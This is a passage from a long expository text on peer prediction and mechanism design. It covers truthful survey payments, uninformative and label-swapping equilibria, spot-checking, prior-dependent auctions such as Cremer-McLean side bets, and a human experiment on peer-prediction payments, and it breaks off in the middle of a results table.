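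Lambert and Shoham (2008), in *Truthful Surveys*, make no assumptions about beliefs. Participants answer on a continuous scale, such as a hotel rating from 0 to 10. In the simplest case, the company running the survey pairs two people, say Ben and Carla, and uses everyone else's ratings to estimate what share of the population would give a lower rating than each of them did. Ben receives a dollar if his rating is lower than Carla's and loses a dollar if it is higher. He also receives two dollars times the difference between the shares, his minus hers.

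Suppose 70% of people would rate the hotel lower than Ben does. He has a 0.7 chance of losing a dollar and a 0.3 chance of winning one, so he loses 40 cents on average. But his share is 0.7 and Carla's averages 0.5, so the other part of his payment earns him 40 cents on average. His total payment averages zero, as it would for any other rating he could give, so when the others are honest, he expects the same payment whether or not he tells the truth.

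Unlike a flat fee, this payment doesn't make every way of answering an equilibrium. If some ratings are more common inside a group than outside it, somebody can profit by choosing a different rating. Because people don't know their groups, the only strategies that are always an equilibrium are those in which everyone draws answers from the same distribution, which could still be the wrong one. If the company has even one participant it trusts, it can estimate the shares from trusted answers instead, and every equilibrium then gives it a representative sample. People might still not give their own opinions, because a survey in which everyone reported a random neighbour's opinion would be just as representative.

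Lambert and Shoham explain why payments can't offer strict incentives if honesty has to be best whatever the distribution of opinions. A participant may already know that distribution, in which case her own opinion tells her nothing new about the others. Each answer then has the same expected payment whatever her opinion, so honesty can't be strictly best for every opinion she might hold.

### Borrowing answers from other restaurants

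With many similar questions, the company can allow people to hold different private beliefs, as long as they perceive things the same way. Radanovic and Faltings give a strictly truthful payment for this case that requires only people's answers and works for any number of possible answers.

Suppose Ann writes "bad" about a restaurant where Ben also ate. The company draws one random answer from each restaurant that Ann didn't visit, and picks two restaurants where that answer was "bad". It then looks at another diner's answer at each of the two. Since everyone perceives meals the same way, Ann expects these further answers to follow the forecast she would make of another diner's answer after a bad meal. She receives 50 cents, plus a dollar if the further answer from the first restaurant matches Ben's, minus 50 cents if the two further answers match each other. On average, this payment equals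 a quadratic score for the forecast that her report implies.

At restaurants like the good one, Ann expects 0.76 for honesty and 0.72 for lying after a bad meal, and 0.84 for honesty and 0.80 for lying after a good one. The company pays only if every possible answer appears at least twice among the random answers it sampled. Without this rule, Ann might choose a common answer just to make a payment more likely. The rule requires at least twice as many other restaurants as there are possible answers.

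### Sorting people into types

When people perceive things differently, the company can try to learn the differences from their answers. If there are only two possible answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule already works, provided that people tend to agree. If there are more, the company could extend Correlated Agreement, which Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues introduced in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016). The mechanism uses a list of which answers occur together more often than chance, and when people differ, it needs a separate list for every pair of people. A course with 1,000 students would need 499,500 lists.

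Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues (2020), in *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users*, sort people into types and learn one list for each pair of types, including each type with itself, so ten types need only 55 lists. In their example, some students grade accurately, some use only the grades A and E, and some, the contrarians, give good essays bad grades and bad essays good ones. The company might learn to reward an A from a student who uses only A and E when an accurate student gave the same essay a B or a contrarian gave it an E.

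The guarantee is approximate. Each pair of people has a table showing how much more often than chance each combination of their answers occurs. Let ε₁ be the largest total difference between any pair's table and the average table for their two types, and let ε₂ be the largest error in the company's estimates of those averages. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no combination of strategies earns anyone more than ε₁ + ε₂ above what she earns when everyone is honest. Answers that ignore the signal earn zero on average, and honesty earns strictly more than zero if everyone's average pay under perfect lists would exceed ε₁ + ε₂.

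The bound can overstate how much someone could gain by lying. In one of the paper's examples, four people fall into two types that tend to disagree with each other. Sorting them into types doesn't change which answers go together for any pair of people, so each pair's list of those answers is exactly right and nobody can gain by lying. Yet ε₁ is 0.2, and an honest person earns only about 0.23 per question, so the guarantee looks almost worthless.

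The number of reports needed to sort people into types grows in proportion to the number of people and the square of the number of possible answers. The number needed to learn the lists from one representative of each type grows with the number of types instead, but this method leaves an error that more data can't remove, because the representative may not be typical. Agarwal and colleagues can remove this error by assuming that each question has a hidden true category and that each person makes errors at fixed rates. Their bound on the number of reports then grows with the seventh power of the number of answers. For five answers, that factor is 78,125 instead of 25, although these bounds describe growth and not how many reports a real survey would need.

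The researchers tested sorting workers into types on eight sets of crowdsourced labels, each from between 10 and 766 workers, for tasks such as recognising dog breeds and spotting spam. With one type for roughly every seven workers, the average worker could gain at most 20% of her expected pay by lying. This figure leaves out ε₂, because too few workers had labelled the same items to measure it. The researchers also used the known correct labels to work out each worker's error rates, so a company whose questions have no known answers would do worse.

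People also have to stay the same type from one question to the next. Two film-goers may agree about dramas but disagree about comedies, and a single list for the pair would be wrong for both. And participants must not be able to work out who their peers are likely to be, so a course would have to remove names from the essays.

| Method | Differences it allows | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|
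| Differential peer prediction | Perception, if everyone knows how people differ | Simple timing, since the expert answers last or answers hypothetical questions |
| Forecasts before and after | Private beliefs | More than two answers, and any question about something people have already experienced |
| Answers from other restaurants | Private beliefs | Single questions |
| Consistency payments | Both | Strict incentives |
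| Lambert and Shoham's survey | Both | Strict incentives, and knowing any one person's opinion |
| Sorting people into types | Perception | Exactness, and a lot of data |

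## Can a rule that ignores the prior make honesty the best-paid equilibrium?

A strictly truthful payment makes honesty each diner's best reply when the others are honest, but the diners can still earn more by all doing something else. Radanovic and Faltings's payment, for example, scores each diner's forecast and fines people who give the same answer but different forecasts. At the good restaurant, where a quarter of meals are bad, honest diners earn 0.64 on average under the quadratic rule. If everybody writes "good" and forecasts that everybody else will too, each forecast is perfect, nobody pays a fine and everyone earns 1. No diner gains by changing her report alone, so this is also an equilibrium.

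### Equilibria that carry no information

Waggoner and Chen prove that almost every mechanism has equilibria of this kind. They call a strategy uninformative if a participant behaves the same way whatever her signal. In a simplified version of the restaurant's payment game, people choose reports and collect payments without having eaten. The theorem states that the original game has an uninformative equilibrium if and only if the simplified game has a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices, possibly random, that nobody gains by changing alone.

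The proof uses the fact that an uninformative strategy is a single choice made whatever the meal, such as always writing "good" or writing "bad" 30% of the time. Each set of uninformative strategies at the restaurant therefore matches one set of choices in the stripped-down game, and the same reports earn the same payments in both. If the other diners ignore their meals, a diner can't use her own meal to predict what they will write, so her best report is the same after every meal and is also her best report in the stripped-down game.

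John Nash proved in 1951 that every game with finitely many players and choices has an equilibrium if players can randomize. Any mechanism with a finite list of possible reports therefore has an uninformative equilibrium, in which reports don't depend on what the players privately know. Glicksberg's theorem extends this to forecasts and other continuous reports, as long as payments vary continuously with the reports.

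A detail-free mechanism has an uninformative equilibrium in every population without either condition, as long as it has some equilibrium in every population. In a population where nobody learns anything, every equilibrium is uninformative, so the stripped-down game has a Nash equilibrium. The payment formula ignores the prior, so the stripped-down game is the same in every population, and its Nash equilibrium gives each population an uninformative equilibrium.

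Other equilibria carry some information but less than honesty does. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, classified all the equilibria of the original peer prediction method for two signals that make each other less likely. There are always between seven and nine, and everyone uses the same strategy in each. The good restaurant's original payment table has these seven:

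| What every diner does | Average payment |
|---|---|
| Always writes "good" | 0.92 |
| Writes "good" after every good meal and a quarter of the bad ones | 0.70 |
| Reports honestly | 0.64 |
| Writes "good" after every bad meal and five-eighths of the good ones | 0.58 |
| Writes "bad" 30% of the time, whatever she ate | 0.56 |
| Writes "bad" after every bad meal and an eighth of the good ones | 0.54 |
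| Always writes "bad" | 0.28 |

Honesty is the third-best-paid equilibrium. The company can't remove the uninformative equilibria, but it may be able to make them pay less than honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for many questions does this, since a diner who always gives the same answer earns nothing on average. This matters because people may find the better-paid equilibrium. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an online experiment in which participants coordinated on false reports.

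### When everyone swaps the labels

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016) prove in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* that no detail-free mechanism can make honesty pay strictly more than every other equilibrium in every population. The obstacle is the permutation equilibrium, in which everyone relabels the signals in the same way and is otherwise honest.

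Suppose all the diners at the good restaurant write "good" after a bad meal and "bad" after a good one, and swap the labels in their forecasts too. The company receives the same pattern of reports that honest diners would send from the mirror restaurant, where three-quarters of meals are bad. Each diner has the same beliefs about the others' reports as an honest diner at the mirror restaurant who writes the same review, so both face the same choices with the same expected payments. If honesty is a strict equilibrium at the mirror restaurant, swapping is a strict equilibrium at the good one.

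Swapping at the good restaurant therefore earns what honesty earns at the mirror restaurant, and swapping at the mirror restaurant earns what honesty earns at the good one. If honesty pays strictly more than swapping at one restaurant, it must pay strictly less at the other. The argument is the same as when Ann swapped two labels by herself, but here everyone swaps, so the result holds even for payments that penalise a lone swapper.

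The company could try to break the tie by giving each diner ten cents whenever her peer writes "good". She can't affect her peer's report, so her incentives don't change. At the good restaurant, honest diners gain 7.5 cents on average and swappers gain 2.5. At the mirror restaurant, these amounts are reversed.

With more answers, the proof uses a cycle of populations. Suppose people relabel slow service as normal, normal as fast and fast as slow. The relabelled reports from one population look like honest reports from a second, those from the second like honest reports from a third, and those from the third like honest reports from the first. If honesty always paid strictly more than relabelling, the honest payment would fall at each step yet return to its starting value, which is impossible. So in at least one of the three populations, the relabelled equilibrium pays at least as much as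 honesty.

The proof covers mechanisms that ask for any kind of report, including forecasts, from any number of participants. The only exceptions are mechanisms in which relabelling the signals leaves honest reports unchanged. A detail-free mechanism can therefore guarantee at most that honesty pays strictly more than everything except relabelling.

### What a known prior adds

A company that knows it is paying diners at the good restaurant can rule out the swap. Under its original table, a diner should write "bad" if she thinks her peer has more than a 0.3 chance of writing "bad". If everyone else swaps, that chance is 0.6 after a bad meal and 0.8 after a good one. Both are above 0.3, so she writes "bad" after either meal, and swapping isn't an equilibrium.

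Kong and colleagues use the prior to make honesty pay strictly more than every other equilibrium. They first choose a payment table under which honesty pays more than every other informative equilibrium. For the good restaurant, one of their formulas pays 1 for a match on "bad", 0.41 for a match on "good" and nothing otherwise. Honesty then earns 0.345 on average, and the next-best informative equilibria earn 0.334.

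If every diner always wrote "bad", each would still earn 1. The company therefore penalises a diner whenever all the other diners give the same answer. Her own report can't affect whether she is penalised, so the penalty preserves every equilibrium but lowers the payments in the unanimous ones. Honest diners sometimes all agree too, so the penalty works only if the group is large enough to make that rare.

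The number of people required depends on the prior. If the share of good meals is equally likely to be anything from 50% to 90%, Kong and colleagues need at most 30 people. By their condition, the good restaurant needs about 190, because its share of good meals could be so close to 100% that even a long run of honest reports would all be "good". The method also works only with two signals, one of which must be more common than the other. If both are equally common, swapping the labels leaves the joint distribution of two people's reports unchanged, so even a company that knows the prior can't tell honest reports from swapped ones.

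### Rewarding disagreement

Kong and Schoenebeck's Disagreement Mechanism achieves nearly the best possible detail-free guarantee for a single question. It starts from the payment at the beginning of this section, with a fine that grows with the difference between the two forecasts. It then makes two changes that don't affect anyone's best replies.

First, the company splits the participants into two groups, which play separately. It deducts each group's total earnings from the other's, split equally among its members, so all the payments add up to zero. Nobody can influence the other group's earnings. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in the published version of the same paper, require at least three people in each group.

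Second, each person receives a bonus based on two other participants chosen at random. The company measures the gap between their forecasts p and q with the Hellinger divergence,

D = Σ (√p − √q)².

The bonus is D if the two gave different answers and −√D if they gave the same answer. Participants as a group therefore earn more when people with different answers make different forecasts and people with the same answer make the same forecast.

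At the good restaurant, the two honest forecasts for "bad" are 0.4 and 0.2, so D is 0.049. Two honest diners disagree 30% of the time, so honesty earns an average bonus of 0.015. If everyone writes "good" and forecasts 100% "good", nobody disagrees and the bonus is zero. The remaining payments cancel out, so honesty now pays more. Swapping the labels doesn't change any of the gaps, so it also earns 0.015.

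The proof that everything else earns less relies on information monotonicity (the data processing inequality), the principle that distorting a signal can't add information to it. If people also write "good" after half of their bad meals, their best forecasts for "bad" fall to 0.2 and 0.1, and D falls from 0.049 to 0.020.

This is because D depends on the ratio between the two forecasts for each answer. Before the change, a diner who ate well gave "bad" half the probability that a diner who ate badly did, and gave "good" 1.33 times the probability. Moving half of the bad meals into "good" mixes these ratios, and the new ratio for "good" is their weighted average, 1.125. D is a weighted sum of (√x − 1)², where x is the ratio for each answer. This function is convex, so its value at an average is never more than the average of its values. Mixing two signals therefore brings the forecasts closer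 unless the signals had the same ratio to begin with. Kong and Schoenebeck exclude populations in which two signals always have the same ratio, so relabelling is the only strategy that preserves every gap.

Some equilibria involve inaccurate forecasts, which could widen the gaps artificially. The penalty for giving the same answer but different forecasts counters this. Kong and Schoenebeck show that participants in any equilibrium earn no more than the total divergence they would produce if they kept their answers but forecast accurately.

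The guarantee covers only equilibria in which everyone uses the same strategy. Suppose the company asks six people whether service was slow, normal or fast, and splits them into two groups of three. In each group, one person always writes "slow", one "normal" and one "fast", and each forecasts the other two answers at 50% each. Every forecast is exactly right, and nobody has to pay attention to the service. The average bonus is 0.80.

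This takes more coordination than agreeing on one answer, and Kong and Schoenebeck prove that any gain from such arrangements approaches zero as the group grows. But their upper bound on the gain is about 11/√n for n people and two answers, which falls below the good restaurant's honest bonus only at around 600,000 diners. The true gain may shrink much faster.

Rounding seems to me the more immediate difficulty. Two honest diners who ate badly and forecast 0.40 and 0.35 produce a bonus of −0.052, which is larger in size than the 0.049 from two honest diners who disagree. If the forecasts of diners with the same answer always differed by about five percentage points, honesty would earn less than unanimity, which has no such noise. Differential peer prediction, described in the previous section, gives honesty the same rank without comparing forecasts in this way, but it requires one participant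 to answer last.

In *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023) lower the pay for uninformative reports by having people forecast in turn. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. Each person earns the amount by which she moved the previous forecast closer to the final one, except for the last few, who receive a flat fee. If everyone repeats the same number, nobody moves the forecast and this payment is zero. The method needs a large pool of people who share a prior and whose signals are related only through the truth.

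### Coordinating on a cheaper signal

All these rankings assume that each person has only one signal about each question. But a diner sees the decor as well as the food, and a student who grades essays can see their length and spelling mistakes at a glance. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that when people have such extra signals, no detail-free mechanism can guarantee that honestly reporting the signal the designer wants is the best equilibrium for everyone.

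Suppose judging a meal takes effort and noticing the decor takes none. If diners' opinions of the decor had the same joint distribution as their opinions of the food, a detail-free rule would pay them the same for reporting either, so they would all prefer to report the decor and save the effort. The designer could not tell from the reports whether diners were describing the food or the decor.

Reporting an easily observed signal can also pay more than honest reporting, even before counting the effort saved, as checking only style did for the essay graders in an earlier section. Suppose that in 100 random pairs of diners, both find the decor shabby in 20 pairs, both find it fine in 70, and the two disagree in 10, and that the decor is unrelated to the food. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays 7.5 cents on average for honest reports about the food and 27.5 cents if everyone reports the decor instead.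 The same switch raises the Disagreement Mechanism's average bonus from 0.015 to 0.067. The mechanism's theorem doesn't rule this out, because participants in its model have no second signal to report.

*Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2020) considers whether a large class could settle on the same superficial feature. Students may not all pick spelling or length, but they could still give similar grades by combining several such features.

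*Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes Kong and Schoenebeck's payments for expertise, covered earlier, as a partial solution to this problem.

### Checking some of the answers

Gao and colleagues suggest that a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, check a random share of the reports. The company can pay people for agreeing with the evaluator on the checked items and either use peer prediction or pay a flat amount on the rest. They prove that under broad conditions peer prediction requires more checks than the flat payment, even though it adds a second incentive.

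In the decor example, suppose an inspector judges meals just as another honest diner would, and the company applies Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule to a diner's report and the inspector's. A checked report then earns 7.5 cents on average if it is honest and nothing if it describes the decor. If judging the food costs 1.5 cents of effort and unchecked reports earn a flat amount, the company has to check 20% of all reports to make the effort worthwhile. Honesty is then each diner's best choice whatever the others do.

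If the company instead pays for agreement with other diners on unchecked reports, checking 20% of reports is far from enough. At that rate, diners who all report the decor earn 0.8 × 27.5 = 22 cents each on average, while honest diners earn 6 cents after the cost of effort. Honest diners earn as much only when the company checks 78% of the reports. Multiplying all the payments by ten reduces the required checking rate to 2% with flat pay but only to 73% with peer prediction, because higher peer payments also increase the reward for agreeing about the decor.

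The proof compares the two approaches in the same way. With flat pay, the company has to persuade only one diner at a time to make the effort, but with peer payments it must also overcome the reward for doing what everyone else does. Gao and colleagues say that every detail-free mechanism they knew of meets their conditions, though their list doesn't include the Disagreement Mechanism. A flat-pay system of this kind worked well over three years of grading in a large class.

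Another design, attributed to de Alfaro and colleagues, arranges students in layers. Teaching assistants check the top layer, and students in each lower layer are paid for agreeing with the layer above. If the top layer has enough incentive to be honest, so does the next, and so on down. This works only if students know which layer they are in.

*Spot Check Equivalence* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) challenges the conclusion that peer prediction makes things worse. It measures a mechanism by the share of items an employer would have to check to get the same effort for the same money. In one simulation, 50 workers each label 50 items and compete for pay based on their rank. When they make 60% of full effort, Correlated Agreement is equivalent to checking slightly less than half of the items, and paying for simple agreement is equivalent to checking more than 60%.

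These results depend on what lazy workers know. In the simulation, a worker who makes less effort gets a noisier signal, and the noise is independent across workers. In Gao and colleagues' model, lazy workers all see the same superficial feature. Before choosing between peer payments and checks, an employer should therefore look for features that workers could notice with little effort and agree on.

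### How much does relabelling matter?

Relabelling is a less serious threat than unanimity or low-effort signals. Kong and Schoenebeck call it unnatural and risky because it takes extreme coordination. A diner who swaps "good" and "bad" while the others are honest loses money. If everyone swaps, she earns no more in the Disagreement Mechanism than if everyone were honest. Swapping also saves no effort, because she still has to judge the meal first. Strangers are also most likely to expect one another to call a good meal "good", since that is the word's ordinary meaning.

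Waggoner and Chen mention two common ways to steer people towards a useful equilibrium. One is to make that equilibrium obvious, as the ESP game does by giving its players only the image in common. This makes it hard for players to agree on a swap, but they can still coordinate on a feature of the image that is easy to spot. The other is to verify a few answers or include some trustworthy participants.

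A few checks are enough to detect a swap. At restaurants like the good one, honest reports match an inspector's 70% of the time and swapped reports match 30% of the time, so ten inspected meals would usually show whether people are reporting honestly or swapping, however many reviews the company has. But to stop people from reviewing the decor, the company has to keep checking a share of all the reviews, because each diner must expect that her review could be checked.

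## How does ignorance of the prior limit auctions and other allocation rules?

An auction also depends on how much each bidder would pay for the object, which nobody can check. But because bidders care about who gets the object as well as about money, a seller who knows nothing about the prior can make honesty optimal. In a survey, by contrast, an interest in the outcome leads people to misreport, as when a friend of the owner inflates her review.

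Suppose a seller offers a painting to Ann and Ben, who each value it at 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 dollars and submit sealed bids from the same list. In a second-price auction, the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid, and a coin toss settles ties. If Ann values the painting at 30, bidding 40 hurts her when Ben also bids 40, because she then has an even chance of overpaying by 10. Bidding 20 hurts her when Ben also bids 20, because she then has only an even chance of a gain of 10 that an honest bid would guarantee. Against Ben's other bids, neither lie earns her more than an honest bid.

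Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that no other bid earns Ann more, whatever Ben does. Every false bid also earns her less than honesty against at least one of Ben's possible bids, so honesty is strictly best if she thinks each of those bids has some chance. One detail-free rule thus gives strict incentives under all such priors, which is impossible with payments for survey answers alone.

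### Truthful under every prior

When values are private, meaning that each person's value depends only on her own information, a mechanism is truthful under every prior if and only if honesty is a dominant strategy. Economists usually credit this theorem to Ledyard's *Incentive compatibility and incomplete information* (1978). In *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (1979), d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet proved a closely related result for people who have no beliefs about one another. If honesty is everyone's best reply to honest others for every possible combination of values, it is a dominant strategy.

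To see why, suppose an auction is truthful under every prior. One of these priors makes Ann almost certain that Ben's value is 20. He bids honestly, so he bids 20, and honesty must be her best reply to that bid. The same argument applies to each of his other possible values. Every bid he could make is the honest bid for some value, so honesty is her best reply to all of them. Conversely, a bid that is best against each of Ben's bids is also best on average, whatever probabilities Ann gives them.

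The same argument applies to a restaurant guide that pays a diner t(r, x) when she reports r and her peer reports x. If the payment is truthful under every prior, honesty must be best against each x separately. After a bad meal this requires t(0, x) ≥ t(1, x), and after a good meal it requires t(1, x) ≥ t(0, x). The two payments must be equal, so the diner's report can't affect her pay. The same conclusion followed earlier from the Dirichlet priors, for a smaller class of populations.

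These inequalities don't force the auction's payments to be equal, because bidders with different values want different outcomes. If the price is 30, a bidder who values the painting at 40 wants to win, and one who values it at 20 wants to lose. By contrast, diners who care only about their pay all prefer more money, whatever they ate.

### Keeping the money in the family

Now suppose that Ann and Ben have inherited the painting together, so there is no seller to take the winner's payment. If Ann wins and pays Ben his own bid, he has a reason to bid more than his value. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet note that a rule with dominant strategies that always gives the object to the person who values it most usually can't also balance the budget, or make the payments add up to zero. No such rule can balance the budget for Ann and Ben.

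A designer who knows the prior can use the expected-externality mechanism. Suppose the five values are equally likely, and Ann's and Ben's values are independent. Ann receives a bonus equal to the value Ben can expect to get from the painting given her bid, and Ben pays it. Ben's bonus is calculated the same way from his bid, and Ann pays it.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20 |
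| 10 | 30% | 19 |
| 20 | 50% | 16 |
| 30 | 70% | 11 |
| 40 | 90% | 4 |

If Ann bids 40 dollars and Ben bids 20, she gets the painting, receives a bonus of 4 and pays Ben's bonus of 16, so she pays him 12 on net. Their net payments always sum to zero. If Ann's value is 20, an honest bid gives her 0.5 × 20 + 16 = 26 on average before she pays Ben's bonus, which her bid doesn't affect. Bidding 10 or 30 gives her 25. Her bonus makes her count Ben's expected benefit as her own, so she wants the painting to go to whoever values it more.

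The bonuses are right only for this prior. If Ann finds out that Ben almost certainly values the painting at 40, she expects to lose anyway, so she does better to bid 0 and collect 20 instead of 16. Independence also means that a person's beliefs about others don't depend on her own value, so the designer knows everyone's beliefs. In the companion chapter *On Bayesian Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this condition rather restrictive. They also proved that the budget can balance under some correlated priors.

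### Side bets on a rival's value

A seller who knows how bidders' values are correlated can earn much more than in a second-price auction. *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (Cremer and McLean, 1988) characterises when such a seller can earn as much as one who knows exactly what each bidder would pay. The seller does this by attaching side bets to the auction, as in Carroll's example from the first section. *An Experimental Study of Crémer–McLean Auctions* (Nishimura, 2022) gives a version for two bidders and our five values.

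Two bidders each value a painting at 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40, with each value equally likely. A bidder's rival has the same value as she does with probability 0.4, and each of the other four values with probability 0.15. On average, the painting is worth 26 to the higher-value bidder, but a second-price auction earns the seller only 14, leaving 6 for each bidder. The seller therefore adds a bet that depends only on the rival's bid. A bidder receives 18 if her rival bids 0 and 12 if the rival bids 10, neither pays nor receives anything if the rival bids 20, and pays 18 if the rival bids 30 and 42 if the rival bids 40.

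A bidder can't affect her own bet, so honesty remains dominant. But a bidder who values the painting at 40 expects her rival to value it highly too, and the bet costs her 15 on average:

0.15 × (18 + 12 + 0 − 18) − 0.4 × 42 = −15.

She also expects to gain 0.15 × (40 + 30 + 20 + 10) = 15 from the auction, so her expected net gain is zero. The other bidders break even on average too, and the seller collects all 26.

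The bets work only if the seller is right about the correlation between the bidders' values. The last three columns show what a bidder earns on average from the auction and the bet together, depending on how often the rival's value matches hers.

| Value | Gain from the auction, as assumed | Side bet, as assumed | Total if values match 40% of the time (as assumed) | Total if 20% (independent values) | Total if 60% |
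|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.50 | −1.50 | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 20 | 4.50 | −4.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 9 | −9 | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| 40 | 15 | −15 | 0 | 14 | −14 |

If the values are in fact independent, bidders with low values expect to lose money and stay away, while a bidder with a value of 40 keeps 14. If the correlation is stronger than the seller thinks, the bidders who would pay the most stay away.

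In a first-price version, the winner pays her own bid and the side bet depends on both bids. It works much like peer prediction, since the bet breaks even on average for an honest bidder and loses money for one who lies. This makes honesty depend on the prior too. If Nishimura's bets are used when values are independent, a bidder who values the painting at 20 loses 1 on average if she bids honestly and breaks even if she bids 10.

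Nishimura also tested both versions on 150 people, who played 40 rounds in fixed pairs and couldn't opt out. The participants knew the correct prior but tended to bid more than their values. The seller's revenue was 24% above the prediction in the first-price version and 83% above it in the second-price version, and participants lost money on average. One possible reason is spite, since in the second-price version a higher bid worsens the rival's bet. Outside the laboratory, such bidders would probably stay away, and others might be unable to pay, since a bidder whose rival bids 40 owes 42 for the bet even if she doesn't get the painting.

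### Guarantees that hold whatever people believe

A seller who doesn't trust any prior may want an auction that is truthful under all beliefs. With private values, truthful reporting must then be a dominant strategy. But a painting's worth to Ann may also depend on what Ben knows about it. Suppose each of them hires an appraiser, and the painting is worth to each person their own appraisal plus half of the other's. The seller gives the painting to the person who reports the higher appraisal, at a price of 1.5 times the other's report.

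If Ann's appraisal is 20 and Ben's is 10, the painting is worth 25 to Ann and she pays 15. When Ben is honest, her gain from winning is her appraisal minus his, so she wants to win exactly when hers is higher. Honesty is then her best choice whatever Ben's appraisal is, a property called ex post incentive compatibility. It is weaker than dominance because it assumes Ben is honest. If he reports 18 instead of 10, Ann pays 27 for a painting worth 25 to her. Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin wrote about "detail-free" auction rules in 2000 (Bergemann and Morris, *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, 2012).

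In 2005, Bergemann and Morris asked when truthfulness under all possible beliefs is equivalent to ex post incentive compatibility. They let each participant's private information include her beliefs about the others, so a mechanism could respond to those beliefs. The two conditions are equivalent if the designer wants one particular outcome for each combination of values, or if people value money in the same way and payments are unrestricted. The equivalence can fail if payments must balance, because a mechanism that responds to beliefs may then succeed whatever those beliefs are, even though no ex post incentive compatible mechanism exists.

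For sellers who judge an auction by its worst case, *Foundations of Dominant Strategy Mechanisms* offers a justification for requiring a guarantee that holds whatever bidders believe. The revenue from a dominant-strategy auction doesn't change with the bidders' beliefs, while an auction tuned to particular beliefs can do badly under others. The guarantee may seem too cautious for a seller who has some idea of what bidders think. Zhou (2025) studies intermediate cases, such as a designer who knows the distribution of values but not what bidders believe about one another.

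### The same beliefs, different values

Side bets can fail even when the seller knows the prior, because they rely on bidders with different values having different beliefs about their rivals. Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, points out that full extraction depends on the assumption that a person's beliefs determine her preferences.

Suppose some bidders who value the painting at 40 have the same beliefs about their rivals as those who value it at 30. A bidder who values it at 40 can then bid 30 and take the same bets as one who values it at 30. She expects to win just as often, 65% of the time, and to pay the same amount, but the painting is worth 10 more to her. She therefore keeps at least 6.50 on average, unless the seller drives away the bidders with a value of 30. Neeman uses an example in which people contribute to a public good to show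 that this problem can remain even when their information is highly correlated.

If each bidder has a fixed, finite number of possible types, the seller can extract the full surplus under almost every prior. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, object that this family of priors leaves out mixtures. Suppose bidders come from one population 99% of the time and from another 1% of the time, and they know which. If beliefs don't determine values in the second population, the seller can't extract the full surplus from the mixture either. So if a family of priors includes all mixtures and even one prior like the second population's, full extraction is the exception in that family.

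Chen and Xiong reached the opposite conclusion in 2013, using a different definition of "typical" based on how close priors are to one another. By that definition, priors that allow full extraction are typical. Both results can hold, because a prior may rule out full extraction and still be very close to one that allows it. The disagreement may matter little to a seller, who loses little revenue if only 1% of a mixture of priors rules out full extraction. Both results also assume that the seller knows the prior, so neither helps a seller who doesn't.

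### Learning the prior from reports

A seller who doesn't know the prior can learn it from past bids. In a second-price auction, the seller can experiment with a reserve price, the lowest price at which the object will sell, and bidders stay honest even if the seller chooses it badly. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design*, a paper from December 2025, contrasts this with paying people for reports that nobody can check. In that setting, a badly chosen payment makes people lie, and their lies distort the estimates the principal uses to calculate the next payment.

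Its scheme therefore has to keep people honest from the start. Like the side bets, the cheapest payments for a known prior only cover people's costs, so the scheme adds the margin for error described earlier. If no payment exceeds a dollar and that margin is ten cents, the payments remain truthful as long as each of the principal's estimates of a labeller's beliefs is off by at most five percentage points.

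The principal updates the estimates at the start of each phase, and each phase is twice as long as the last. The scheme's total overpayment has square-root growth, and the paper proves that no other scheme can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The proof uses two populations that are hard to distinguish by their reports, but the cheapest payments for one don't work for the other.

In a simulation, three labellers with accuracies of 68%, 70% and 72% sorted a million items into three categories. No labeller would have gained by lying or guessing at any point in 1,000 runs. But the scheme needed verified answers for about the first 100,000 items, which cost about a third as much as the labellers' effort over the whole run. The simulation also used the true distribution to decide how many verified answers to buy, while a real principal would have to guess.

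## Do people and language models answer truthfully under these payments?

The theorems describe participants who work out their expected pay and trust everyone else to be honest. Real participants may not understand the payments, or may find a false report that earns the whole group more. They may also tell the truth even when their pay does not depend on it. To find out which of these happens, researchers need a comparison group that earns a flat fee, and questions whose answers they already know, so that they can recognise false reports.

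### A game about candy

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested peer prediction in an online game with 1,988 players. In the game, a few children visit a house on Halloween. In half of the houses 20% of the candies are M&M's, in the other half 70% are, and the rest are gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one candy and then tells a clown which kind it was, truthfully or not. The clown pays each child based on what all of them claim. The researchers chose the payments to suit these probabilities, so the game relied on a known prior, which makes the problem easier than the one detail-free mechanisms face.

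Under the first payment table, a player earned $1.50 if she and a random peer both claimed M&M's and $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears. She earned $0.30 if only the peer claimed M&M's and $0.10 if only she did. Groups stayed together for 20 or 30 rounds and saw totals of earlier claims. Each player's bonus was her average payment over all rounds. The gains from honesty in this table follow from the payments and the candy probabilities, assuming the other players are honest.

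| Payments | Gain from honesty after an M&M | Gain from honesty after a gummy bear | Average pay if all are honest | Pay if all give the same answer | Groups honest at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First table, 3 players | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 1.50 or 1.20 | 5% at most |
| Every match pays 1.50, 3 players | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.98 | 1.50 | under 4% |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium, 4 players | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.80 | none |
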